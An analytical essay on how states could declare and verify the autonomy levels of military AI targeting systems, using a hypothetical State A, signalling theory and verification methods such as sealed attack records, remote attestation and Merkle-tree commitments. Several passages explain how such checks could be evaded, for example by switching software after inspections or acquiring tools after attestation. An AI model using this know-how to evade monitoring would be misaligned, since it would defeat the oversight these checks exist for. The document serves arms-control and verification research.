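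States can also *leave out whole classes of system*. Coe and Vaynman note that the nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. They defend this omission against critics by arguing that a deal covering the bases might have been impossible, because inspectors there could have identified targets for an American attack.

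Omitting a class of systems leaves the recipient worse off than any of the other remedies, because it learns nothing about those systems and can't rule out that the state has relabelled others to hide them too. If State A left out air defence, for example, it might start describing some of its artillery software as air defence. It should at least list the classes it has omitted, so that its neighbours don't assume it has no such systems.

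A reasonable compromise would be for State A to declare confidentially how many posts it has at each autonomy level and to describe the other fields once for the whole system. That description would have 1,024 possible values (4 × 4 × 64), or 10 bits. Together with the totals, it would reveal about 25 bits instead of 720. The neighbours would know what kind of system State A has and how many posts may fire without approval, but not which ones.

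The field for the highest autonomy level allowed in war is harder to settle. Filling it in comes close to disclosing a war plan, so it is the strongest candidate for delay or omission, but it is probably also the field the neighbours care about most.

### When disclosure helps the state that gives it

Some information helps the state that reveals it, by frightening or calming an enemy, although the discussion so far has treated disclosure only as a disadvantage that State A accepts in return for an agreement. Coe and Vaynman leave these benefits out of their model, reasoning that a state would publish anything that helped it, with or without an agreement.

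This is true of tanks in a parade, which anyone can see, but it is less convincing for a statement that drones wait for approval. State A benefits from that statement only if its rivals believe it, and a press release wouldn't persuade them. A regular exchange with agreed definitions and a way to ask questions might persuade them. If so, the agreement would create a benefit that State A could not get by publishing the same words on its own.

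Vaynman and Volpe found that West German officials feared Soviet industrial espionage during the 1967 negotiations over inspections of civilian nuclear plants. But the officials also recognised that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the nuclear plants revealed almost nothing about West Germany's forces, whereas an AI system may be connected to much of an army.

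Disclosure can also deter attacks. If State A declares that eight posts act unless stopped, an enemy learns that killing the officers there won't stop the guns, so it has less to gain from striking those posts first. But the same entry will worry neighbours who had no plans to attack.

Deterrence requires a strength to reveal, and the British Admiralty had no reserves to show. Coe and Vaynman cite research showing that even a strong state may hide a military advantage, at the risk of war, because its opponent would prepare for anything it revealed.

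State A would probably gain most from convincing its neighbours that 52 of its 60 posts need an officer's approval to fire, because the neighbours would then be less likely to mistake a software error for an order or to strike first out of fear. But a state whose posts all fired without approval would also have a strong reason to send the same entry.

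## What a rival can conclude from a declaration

A state whose guns all fire without an officer's approval has as much reason to write that an officer approves each target as a state where this is true. A neighbour reading that entry therefore has to consider how likely each kind of state would be to write it. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly as it applies to salesmen and armies. In their work, parties with opposed interests can still inform each other when their interests partly overlap, when a lie would hurt the speaker more than the truth, or when somebody can prove the claim.

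### Words that cost nothing

*Cheap talk* is a statement that takes no sacrifice to make and that nobody can check or enforce. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who doesn't. The sender describes the fact, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. If the two want somewhat different things, the sender reveals only which of several broad ranges the fact falls into. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the original proof, but the result stands.

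Suppose, for example, that State A can score the human control over its strike systems from 0 to 100, and its neighbour thinks every score is equally likely. The neighbour wants to relax its own forces by the same number of points as the true score, while State A wants it to relax them by ten points more. If the neighbour believed exact declared scores, State A would add ten to each. The neighbour would learn to subtract ten, State A would start adding twenty, and the declared scores would soon be useless.

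State A could still communicate honestly with two words, "low" for scores below 30 and "high" for scores above 30. The neighbour relaxes by 15 when it hears "low" and by 65 when it hears "high", which are the midpoints of the two ranges. If the true score is 30, State A would like a response of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it does better to say "low" when the score is below 30 and "high" when it is above. If State A wanted a response only five points above its true score, three ranges could work. If it wanted one 25 or more points above, nothing it said would carry any information.

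Coarse fields can therefore make a declaration more believable as well as protect secrets. A neighbour may have good reason to believe a rating of "high" when it would have to ignore an exact score of "87".

Analysts disagree about how much the interests of military rivals overlap. Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers that both hold back and races only if it expects the other to race. But a state that had decided to race would probably still want its rival to hold back, so it might make the same promises of restraint as an honest state. CNAS, a Washington research institute, argues that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding unintended escalation (2026). If so, their statements about accidents should be more informative than their statements about their own restraint.

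A rival can also learn more by asking about several things at once. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) cites work showing that cheap talk on several issues can inform a listener even where talk on a single issue could not. State A might overstate human control over both its drones and its artillery, but if its neighbour asks which of the two is under more human control, State A cannot exaggerate both. If suspicion of either would harm State A equally, it gains nothing by naming the wrong one.

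### Signals that a liar would not pay for

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why German leaders in July 1914 did not just ask Russia and Britain whether they would fight. In his model, one state decides how much to take from another without knowing how willing the other is to resist. The threatened state may first announce what it would fight for. If it loses nothing by making this announcement, the aggressor takes the same amount whatever it hears. Every state, including one that would never fight, would make whichever announcement led the aggressor to take the least, so the aggressor would learn nothing from it.

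On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia would talk that way whether or not it meant to fight. Their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The states in Fearon's model want to look tougher than they are, while State A wants to look more careful than it is, but in both cases the listener cannot tell from the statement alone whether it is true.

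Fearon argues that a signal is informative only if its cost might deter a bluffing state from sending it. His examples include mobilising troops and signing alliances. A later article, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997), distinguishes *sinking costs*, which leaders incur at once, from *tying hands*, where they incur costs only if they break their word. In that model leaders never bluff, and Fearon treats it as a puzzle that real leaders sometimes do.

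Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds installment costs, which a state incurs over time, and reducible costs, which it can later lower. In his experiments, all four kinds made a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low. State A could take on an installment cost by paying every year for a second officer to check targets at each of its 60 command posts. An army that planned to let its guns fire on their own would be wasting those salaries.

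Filling in a form involves no such expense. The form's credibility has to come from tied hands, meaning the harm State A would suffer if its neighbours caught it lying. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country gained from it. That leaves the reaction of other governments, which might stop believing State A on other subjects too. This prospect deters lying only if State A expects to need their trust later.

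### When silence counts against the silent

If a state can prove its claims, a rival can learn something from its silence. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with closed boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. Buyers can count the apples afterwards, so the seller cannot lie, but he may say as little as he likes. If he says nothing about a box, buyers should assume it is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should assume exactly six, so the seller does best to give the true number.

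In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who knows several facts about his product, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". By the same reasoning, a neighbour should assume the worst if State A leaves the field on autonomy blank. But the argument depends on conditions that are harder for armies to meet than for apple sellers.

The claim must be precise enough to prove. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which nobody can check, partly because "best" is so vague. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is much closer to the doctor's claim. A specific answer such as "acts after approval" is easier to check, though still much harder than a diamond's weight.

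Buyers must also be able to tell when the seller is holding something back, and Milgrom assumes that they can. He finds that when a buyer can take in only a few facts, the seller will pick the most flattering ones. A government can do the same in its own press release about military AI. An agreed form prevents this, because every state answers the same questions and a blank is easy to see.

A rival can draw a conclusion from silence only if the silent state also knows the answer and has no innocent reason to withhold it. State A's capital may leave a field blank because its brigades haven't reported what settings they use. Or it might withhold an entry to avoid helping an enemy jam its radios, whereas Grossman's seller loses nothing by revealing a full box. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* shows that a strong state may hide its strength before a war to surprise its opponent, so the absence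 of a costly signal does not prove weakness.

Grossman's other idea, the warranty, suits AI better. Buyers cannot easily judge how well a factory built a car, but they can see when it breaks down, so the seller can offer to cover breakdowns instead of trying to prove quality. State A could likewise promise compensation and a joint investigation whenever one of its systems fires across the border, whatever the cause. The neighbour would need to see only where the shell landed. A state with careless software would expect to pay more often, so it would have more reason not to offer this. But no court could make State A keep the promise, and having to pay compensation would probably not deter a government from ordering an attack.

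### The conditions that AI declarations meet

The table applies these conditions to a declaration of human approval that nobody inspects.

| What helps a reader learn from it | Whether an AI declaration has it |
|---|---|
| Overlapping interests | Partly. Neither side wants an accidental war, but both want to look careful. |
| A cost to lying | Only as far as the liar fears exposure |
| Proof | Rarely for human approval, more often for equipment that visitors can see |
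| Visible gaps | Yes, if every state fills in the same form |
| A sender who knows the answer | Not always, since settings may differ between units |

According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theory assumes either that senders can lie freely (cheap talk) or that they can withhold information but not falsify it. A declaration about AI falls between these cases. State A can lie, but a captured drone, a defector or an inspection might expose it. How much a neighbour should believe the declaration therefore depends mainly on how much State A would fear being caught in a lie.

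### How far one entry should change a neighbour's mind

Suppose the neighbour thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that State A keeps human approval over *all* its strike systems. It also thinks State A would declare this 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 80 per cent if it were false. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows how often governments lie about their military AI.

Of 100 hypothetical states like State A, 60 keep human approval, and 57 of those declare it. The other 40 don't keep it, but 32 of them declare it anyway. Of the 89 declarations, 57 are true, so a neighbour who receives one should raise its estimate that the state keeps human approval from 60 per cent to 64. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 80, or about 1.19. The declaration is slightly informative but would hardly justify withdrawing a brigade.

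If fear of exposure cut the share of states without approval that falsely claim to have it from 80 per cent to 20, only eight of the 40 would make the claim, and 57 of 65 declarations would be true. The likelihood ratio would rise to 4.75, and the neighbour's belief that a declaration is true would rise to 88 per cent. Honest states would become more credible without changing their behaviour, because fewer other states would be making the same claim falsely.

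The table also gives the neighbour's belief if State A stays silent, and adds a case in which many honest states stay silent for security reasons.

| Case | Declares if true | Declares if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a declaration | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little fear of exposure | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 64% | 27% |
| Strong fear of exposure | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 88% | 9% |
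| Strong fear, but many honest states keep secrets | 60% | 20% | 3 | 82% | 43% |

When states strongly fear exposure and few honest ones have secrets to protect, silence is very strong evidence against a state. If 40 per cent of honest states stay silent to protect their forces, it is much weaker evidence. Honest governments that insist on secrecy therefore make it easier for dishonest ones to stay silent.

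The conclusion also depends on the reader's starting belief. A neighbour that began at 20 per cent would reach only 54 per cent after the more credible declaration, so two allies could read the same entry and reasonably disagree about what to do.

A state's fear of exposure depends on both the chance of discovery and the harm that would follow. If State A gains 10 units from a successful lie and loses 40 if exposed, lying is no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery passes 20 per cent. A bare statement, such as the understanding on military AI that Bessent described in November 2026, belongs near the top row of the table because its terms are too loose for anyone to prove a breach.

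### True today, false in a crisis

Even the 88 per cent applies only to the day of the declaration. State A could switch all 60 posts to the faster setting in a few minutes, and satellites would not detect the change. Suppose the neighbour thinks that half of the states that require human approval today would drop it in a crisis. It should then put the chance that State A will still require approval in a crisis at 44 per cent. That is up from 30 per cent before the declaration, but still too low to rely on.

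Patell and Guest discuss a similar difficulty, which they call the *type shift* problem. Standard theories of signalling treat a state's intentions as fixed, but leaders change their minds or lose office, and a sincere promise may then mean little. With software, this problem can arise without anyone changing their mind. The same commander may sincerely prefer human approval in peacetime and have standing orders to drop it once shelling starts. Armed forces can also acquire new systems quickly. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, points out that because general AI models have broad abilities, civilian models are cheaper to convert to military use, which makes another state's intentions harder to read.

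Some entries on the sample form would stay true for longer than others. The times below are rough guesses for State A's targeting system.

| State A's entry | What would make it false | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Acts after approval | A changed setting and new orders | Minutes |
| Only theatre command may start it | An order giving the authority to units | Hours |
| Does not run or change code | A software update | Days |
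| Does not move equipment | Connecting the software to vehicles | Weeks |
| Does not release weapons | Replacing guns that crews load and fire with automatic ones | Years |

The neighbour cares most about the entry at the top, which is also the easiest to reverse. The entry at the bottom should reassure it more in a crisis, because every shot still needs a gun crew, however fast the software sends orders. State A could make its promise more durable by keeping equipment that cannot fire without people. It would lose speed in battle, which an army planning to automate would not want to give up. But a crew that fires on every order it receives protects against a runaway machine and does little to prevent an attack on a badly chosen target.

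A truthful entry can also mislead. "Acts after approval" is correct whether an officer spends ten minutes on a target or 20 seconds, so it gives almost no evidence of whether anybody really considered the target (its likelihood ratio is about 1). The 88 per cent in the example is only the neighbour's confidence that somebody had to agree.

Even an honest government can be wrong when it declares that all its posts follow a rule. Suppose each of State A's 60 posts has a 99 per cent chance of following the approval rule, independently of the others. The chance that all of them follow it is 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55 per cent, so a declaration made in good faith would be wrong nearly half the time. If neighbours treated every exception as a lie, honest governments would become reluctant to declare anything. It would be better for State A to declare that orders require approval everywhere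 and that it will report exceptions when it finds them.

### What an unchecked declaration is still good for

Declarations are worth making even before anyone can check them, because several of their benefits don't depend on a rival believing what a state declares.

Filling in the form forces both sides to use the same terms. If State A enters "acts after approval" for a system that sends orders unless an officer objects, its neighbour can ask why, and the two may discover that they understood "approval" differently. It is much better to discover this in a meeting than during an exchange of fire. Both states have an interest in clarifying the terms, since even a state that plans to lie needs to know what its rival means by them.

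Other states can also compare a written entry with later evidence. Suppose a neighbour recovers one of State A's drones and finds that it can attack without approval. If State A had declared six months earlier that the drone could not do this, the neighbour could show other governments the entry and the drone as evidence that State A broke its word. Without a declaration, the discovery would reveal only a secret weapon. Fearon allows in a footnote that words can carry information if the same states deal with each other often enough, in similar enough situations, for reputations to form. A yearly exchange provides that repetition, but a record takes years to build, and a government that expects war soon may not care about its record.

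The declaration may affect State A's own officials more than the neighbour. Before a minister can sign the form, somebody has to ask the 60 posts which settings they use, and may be the first person in the capital to find out. After the minister signs, an officer who wants to allow the faster setting at another post has to ask for a correction or leave the signed declaration false. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that private companies lead much of AI innovation and may have different motives from their home governments. The form would give State A a reason to demand exact answers from its supplier.

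Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, separates two ways institutions might affect states, by creating commitments and by serving as costly signals. Pressure on State A's own officials is a weak form of commitment, and it can work even if the declaration convinces no foreign reader. It would have the least effect in the states that neighbours fear most, where a leader can order the change and dictate what is written in the paperwork.

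After an accident, an earlier declaration can help a neighbouring state judge the explanation. Suppose a shell from one of State A's batteries lands in a village across the border, and State A blames its software. If State A had declared that the system acts after approval, the neighbour knows that an officer should have approved the target, and can ask who that officer was and what the screen showed. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend setting up a standing channel before a crisis, drawing on experience with a US-China agreement on military encounters at sea. Officials who already met regularly could consult the declaration when they discussed the shell.

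Declaring human approval also makes it harder for State A to claim that the guns fired on their own. A state planning attacks that it could pass off as malfunctions would do better to declare that its systems act unsupervised. The entry therefore constrains State A a little, even without inspectors, though State A could still claim that the software misled the officer or that a unit had ignored its orders.

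An unchecked declaration, such as Belarus's promise in February 2022 that Russian troops would leave, can also harm anyone who relies on it. A neighbour can guard against this by deciding in advance how far it will let a declaration change its plans. At 64 per cent, it might open talks about the next exchange, but it should not take its own forces off alert.

### Whether earlier safety tests still apply

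A declaration can also help a rival judge whether earlier safety tests apply to the system in use. Suppose the supplier of State A's target-ranking model has published good results from tests in which people typed questions and judged the replies. State A's entry says that its system can send orders to artillery. The neighbour then knows that the published tests left out the most dangerous part of the system.

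A rival can accept this conclusion without trusting State A much. A government that wants to look careful has little reason to invent a link between its software and its guns, although it might invent one to frighten an enemy.

A coarse declaration can show that old tests don't apply, but it can't establish that they do. If State A declared that the system only gives advice and has no tools, its entry would match the conditions of the tests. But a state would also write this if it wanted to claim the supplier's good results for its own system. Even if the entry were true, the form does not give the model's version, the data it reads or the instructions the army has added, and a change in any of these could alter the model's behaviour.

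Tests of the complete system also apply only to the settings the testers used. If State A tested its software with officers who had ten minutes for each target, the results would be weak evidence about the eight posts where an order goes out after 15 seconds unless somebody cancels it. The army would need separate trials for that setting, preferably with tired officers and several alarms at once.

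Negotiators could add a yes-or-no field for whether the state has tested the complete system, with its tools connected, at the highest autonomy level it permits. The answer would give an attacker little help because it would not include the test results. A rival could believe a "no" because it is embarrassing to admit. State A could easily answer "yes" falsely, but its officials would at least have to find out whether anyone had done the tests.

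## Checking a declaration and keeping it current

A neighbour that doubts State A's declaration can check it for a *misdeclaration*, an entry that does not match the real system, whether by intent or by error. Checks range from reading published budgets to asking for proof of which software a truck is running. The table lists them from least to most intrusive.

| Check | Autonomy level | Human control | Tools |
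|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the form with doctrine, budgets and purchases | Contradictions, such as too few officers to approve targets | Who should have authority on paper | Purchases that a "no" rules out |
| Watching exercises and operations | Signs that nobody had time to decide | Very little | Equipment that the system visibly moves or fires |
| Staged demonstrations | Whether one post waits for approval that day | Whether the operator can stop it | Tools that the hosts choose to use |
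| Sealed records of attacks | Whether somebody approved a particular strike, and how quickly | Which officer's key was in use | Tools used in that strike |
| Proof of running software | Which approved version has started | Not whether a person is at the screen | Tools connected at the start |

### Paperwork and observation

The easiest check uses documents that State A already gives out. If an officer must approve each target at 60 posts around the clock, in three shifts, the army needs at least 180 trained officers for the job. State A would have to explain a training budget that pays for only 70. An order for guns that load and fire themselves would also be hard to reconcile with State A's "no" under "releases weapons".

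Such comparisons can expose a contradiction, but they can't prove that an entry is true. State A could employ all 180 officers and still let orders go out without them.

Exercises and real operations show what the equipment does. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) gives two signs of a weapon acting alone: a reaction that seems too fast for a person, and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than its operators could control. Suppose 40 drones, controlled from a vehicle with four seats, split into 20 groups and attack 20 places within ten seconds. Four people could not have picked those targets in ten seconds, though they might have picked them all before launch.

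A slow reaction is weak evidence that a person decided, because a programmer can add a 30-second delay to software that acts without human approval. Observers can also see a system move a vehicle, but watching it can't establish that it is unable to run code.

### Demonstrations chosen by lot

UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) describes how a state could show restraint without a treaty partner. The state promises to deploy no more than a set number of missiles in silos, seals a declaration cryptographically, and periodically shows that some silos are empty. A public source of random numbers determines which silos the state must show, and satellites photograph them.

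State A could use a random number to choose which of its 60 posts to open to visitors. The visitors would feed recorded drone video into the system, and the officer would approve some targets, reject others and ignore the rest. The ignored targets matter most because if a fire order follows one of them, the system acts unless stopped, regardless of what State A declared. The visitors could also ask the operator to shut the system down without phoning anybody, to test the entry on authority to stop.

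Choosing the post by lot prevents State A from preparing just one post for show, but as with any software demonstration, State A could switch the software back after the visitors leave.

### A sealed record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, consider it virtually impossible to verify by reading a program that it has no autonomous option, and they expect armed forces to find such an inspection far too intrusive. Altmann adds that an army could upload a different version soon after the inspectors had left. Both therefore propose checking attacks after they have happened instead.

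Their method relies on a *hash function*, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a different one. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file, or find a second file that produces the same string. For an armed drone under remote control, the procedure would run as follows:

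1. A recorder at the console stores what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes for the responsible operator and commander.
2. When the operator orders the attack, a "glass box" computes the hash of this record and adds the time. The name means that anyone may examine the box's design.
3. A second glass box on the drone logs the moment of firing and receives the console's hash by radio. The console's time must be the earlier of the two.
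4. An international body collects the hashes at periodic inspections, while the state keeps the records.
5. Months later, the body asks for the records of certain attacks, which it picks at random or because somebody is suspicious. It hashes them again and compares the results.

If State A had edited a record in the meantime, the strings would differ.

State A could put a box at each command post and each battery. The records would show whether an officer approved a target and how long it had been on the screen. They could reveal that an officer approves every target after 20 seconds, which can't be seen from the entry "acts after approval". To cover tools as well, State A could follow *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which recommends that developers log every tool an agent calls, along with the instructions and the result.

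Armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks, and Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible. But Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. Exploding drones also destroy their own recorders, so Altmann would have them send their data to the control station just before they hit. A drone that has lost its radio link can't do this, and a rival would most want to check the autonomy of such drones.

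Gubrud and Altmann also say that a thief who stole the collection of hashes would find only gibberish. That is true of the hashes, but each comes with a time, so the thief would learn how often State A had attacked and when.

The records arrive too late to help in a crisis, since Altmann expects a delay of months and perhaps a year. They also cover only past attacks by weapons that carried the boxes, so they cannot show whether a post that has always waited for approval will continue to do so.

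### Proof of the software that is running

Some chips contain a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that isolates sensitive code from the rest of the machine. Phones use one for fingerprint and face recognition. Such a chip can also perform *remote attestation*, which *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes as proving to somebody who cannot inspect the machine that the expected program is running. In outline, the chip hashes the program and signs the hash with a secret key, and the outsider compares that hash with the hash of the approved version.

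*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) applies a similar check to AI agents. Before an agent runs, the system compares its model, its tools and a hash of its standing instructions with the approved versions, and it refuses to start the agent if anything differs. Those items are close to what State A's form describes. So far the design exists only in simulation, and it checks a request only once, on entry.

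*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent that passes attestation can still silently acquire tools, so the timing of attestation matters. State A's software could pass at noon and connect to a drone at one o'clock. Attestation might show that the program waits for an approval signal, but another program could be sending the signal.

Inspectors could instead re-run a past computation and see whether they get the same answer. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that an inspector can reproduce a modern AI system's results exactly if they know the hardware, the software versions, the model and a few other conditions. To allow this, State A would have to give the inspector its model and its drone video, which it is very unlikely to show a rival.

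A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids this by showing that a hidden computation was correct without revealing its inputs. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* gives a proving time of about 120 seconds for each interaction. At that rate, proving 1,000 target recommendations would take about 33 hours, so inspectors would need to pick a sample. Jois, Kayman and Ozdemir (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, propose a method that needs less computation. The owner seals a record of every step in the computation and opens only a few steps, which the inspector picks at random. They tested the method on an image classifier and a small language model.

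Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, come closest to addressing State A's problem. They suggest that states could prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop by attaching a tamper-resistant processor to the AI chip. They call the idea quite speculative. The owner could stop the verification at any time, or swap the chip for an unrestricted one when war broke out. Each side would also fear that the other had built a back door into the processor. One remedy is for each side to supply its own processor, with the device locking if the two processors disagree. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews a processor of this kind and concludes that it needs more research before it could withstand a determined adversary.

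Most other work on verifying AI agreements is about much larger systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies rules for activities that use thousands of AI chips over several months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit the computing power used to train new models but let states keep using existing ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also concentrates on development, and assumes that governments may spend billions of dollars evading checks. An existing model running on servers in trucks would largely escape such rules.

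Baker and colleagues doubt that interviews and whistleblowers would uncover small deployments, since few people need to be involved. That concern applies less to State A's system, which has 3,000 users, any of whom could report that the faster setting is on. But they would be reporting to a foreign rival, which many armies would call treason.

### Sealing the entries before anyone checks them

State A still has to choose between declaring national totals, which nobody can check post by post, and declaring a full list of posts, which reveals the ones that fire without approval.

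Philippe, Glaser and Felten faced the same problem in 2019 over North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites, and North Korea feared that the list would serve as a target map if talks collapsed. Their answer, *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, is a *cryptographic commitment*. A state hands over a sealed version of its declaration, which it cannot alter afterwards, and opens one entry at a time. State A could use it like this:

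1. It writes an entry for each post, for example "Post 23: acts after approval".
2. It adds a long random number to each entry. The form allows only 4,096 different descriptions, so without this number the neighbour could hash every one of them and see which matched. State A also adds a random number that the neighbour has just supplied, which proves that it sealed the entry after receiving that number.
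3. It hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one string is left. With four blanks to bring the 60 entries up to 64, this takes six rounds. The result is a *Merkle tree*, and the last string is its *root*.
4. It gives the neighbour the root, which fits on a slip of paper and reveals nothing about any post.
5. The neighbour names post 23. State A reveals that entry, its random numbers and the six other hashes needed to recalculate the root. If the neighbour gets the same root, this is the entry that State A sealed, and the other 59 stay hidden.

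State A could publish its totals but keep the individual entries sealed. If visitors found the faster setting at post 23, they could ask State A to open the entry for that post and see whether it was one of the eight declared posts or an undeclared ninth.

The neighbour would still need to know that the sealed entries add up to the published totals. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a hidden inventory of warheads stays within a treaty's limits. State A could use similar proofs to show that exactly eight of its 60 sealed entries say "acts unless stopped", without revealing which.

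The seal proves that an entry has not changed, but it doesn't prove that the entry was true when written. If State A writes "acts after approval" for a post that fires by itself, the false entry will still match the root when State A opens it. The seal does stop State A from waiting until the neighbour has named a post and then writing an entry to suit.

State A could still change the command post to match the sealed entry. A country that had sealed a false warhead count for a missile would need time and equipment to make the missile match, but State A could change how a command post works with a phone call while the visitors were travelling there. Sealed entries are therefore most useful when combined with very short-notice visits or with usage records, which show how the post worked before anyone asked about it.

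### Ten checks out of sixty

Suppose six of State A's 60 entries are false and the neighbour checks ten at random. The first entry checked has a 54 in 60 chance of being true. If it is true, the second has a 53 in 59 chance, and so on down to 45 in 51 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a 32 per cent chance that all ten are true, so the neighbour has a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry.

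This assumes that checking a false entry always reveals it. If it does so only half the time, perhaps because some posts change their settings before the visitors arrive, the neighbour's chance of catching at least one false entry falls to 41 per cent. The sample contains one false entry 42 per cent of the time, and the neighbour then has a 50 per cent chance of catching it. It contains two 21 per cent of the time, with a 75 per cent chance of catching at least one, and three or more 5 per cent of the time, with a chance of 88 per cent or more.

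| False entries among the 60 | Posts checked | Chance of finding one, perfect checks | Chance of finding one, checks that work half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 68% | 41% |
| 6 | 20 | 92% | 67% |
| 1 | 10 | 17% | 8% |

Twenty mediocre checks are about as good as ten perfect ones, so a neighbour that can't improve its methods can ask for more visits instead. Neither better methods nor more visits help much in catching a single false entry.

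The last column also assumes that checks fail independently. If State A's headquarters sent every post the same warning before each visit, the checks would fail together, and extra visits would add almost nothing.

### Systems that nobody declared

A sample of declared systems cannot include an undeclared one. If State A left its six misdeclared posts off the form, the chance of finding one by sampling would fall from 68 per cent to zero.

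Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into two jobs, checking that declared activities are as described and that there are no undeclared ones. A state that wants to cheat will do so where inspection is weaker, so excellent checks on the declared posts may only encourage State A to hide others.

The design for North Korea offers a partial answer. Philippe and colleagues divide the country into 151,200 grid points and give each a sealed entry, although they expect only 100 to 200 points to contain a site. The other entries record that there is no site. If the United States suspects a site somewhere, it names the coordinates, and North Korea must prove whether its declaration includes a site there. If the declaration doesn't include one, a special inspection follows.

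State A could do the same with brigades, which its neighbours already know from exchanges like the Vienna Document's. Suppose it has 90 brigades and seals an entry for each, including 30 that say "no system". To leave out a post, it would then have to seal a false "no system", which a random check could find. With six false entries among the 90, ten perfect checks would find at least one 52 per cent of the time, which is worse than 68 per cent but much better than zero.

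A list of brigades still leaves out software that belongs to no brigade, such as a planning assistant at national headquarters or a cyber unit's agents. If the software runs in a known data centre, the owner could use the method in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which hashes and time-stamps all data going in and out. Inspectors could later ask the owner to show that its declared work accounts for all that traffic. The method would not suit software running on a fleet of trucks, because there is no single cable to monitor.

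For everything else, the neighbour depends on its own spies, satellites and captured equipment. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, also supplement their sealed records with national intelligence and routine inspections, which they expect to reveal any prohibited activity large enough to be a serious strategic threat. That expectation seems optimistic for software, which an army can copy to 60 more posts without building anything.

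### Which changes to report

Software changes too often for State A to report every change, as New START required for nuclear forces. A changed hash would be a poor trigger for a report, since correcting a spelling mistake on a menu changes the hash as completely as removing the approval step does.

A better rule is to report a change only if it alters an answer on the form. State A would still need to notice changes itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that armed forces register each autonomous system together with the state of its model, and link its legal review to that registered state. If a later check found an unauthorised change, the system would lose some or all of its permissions. State A's officials could also go through the form again whenever this check detects a change. Most patches would not alter any answers, so State A would not have to report them.

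This rule alone would miss a new model that behaves differently but leaves every answer the same. The optional field on whether the army has tested the complete system would solve much of this problem. If State A replaced its target-ranking model, its answer would go back to "no" until it had repeated the trials, and it would have to report the change. The time limits below are only suggestions.

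| Change | When State A tells its neighbour |
|---|---|
| A patch that alters no answer | Never |
| A new model, not yet tested with its tools | Within 30 days |
| Permission for the faster setting at up to four more posts in 30 days | In the next six-monthly totals |
| The same permission at five or more posts in 30 days | Within 24 hours |
| A new tool category, or authority to start passing to a lower rank | Before first use |
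| A change that gives people more control | In the next six-monthly declaration |

Changes that let software do more by itself have the shorter deadlines because they are the changes a neighbour might have to react to. State A could stay below the threshold by adding four posts every month, but the next totals would show 24 more posts.

State A could avoid revealing when a particular brigade receives permission by sending a new root every Monday, even if nothing had changed. Each root would use new random numbers, so it would look different every week and the neighbour couldn't tell whether any entries had changed. Philippe and colleagues suggest that the state sign each commitment and include a hash of the previous one, which binds the state to its whole history of commitments. If a shell landed across the border in March, the neighbour could ask in April to see the entry for that battery's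 command post as it stood in the week of the attack.

### When settings change in a crisis

The eight posts already permitted to use the faster setting wouldn't need to report each use. Their permission wouldn't have changed, and the usage records would cover the attacks.

A harder question is what should happen if the theatre commander gives permission to all 60 posts on the first day of a war. No army will send its enemy a list of posts during the fighting, but an army might send one line to say that its peacetime entries no longer apply.

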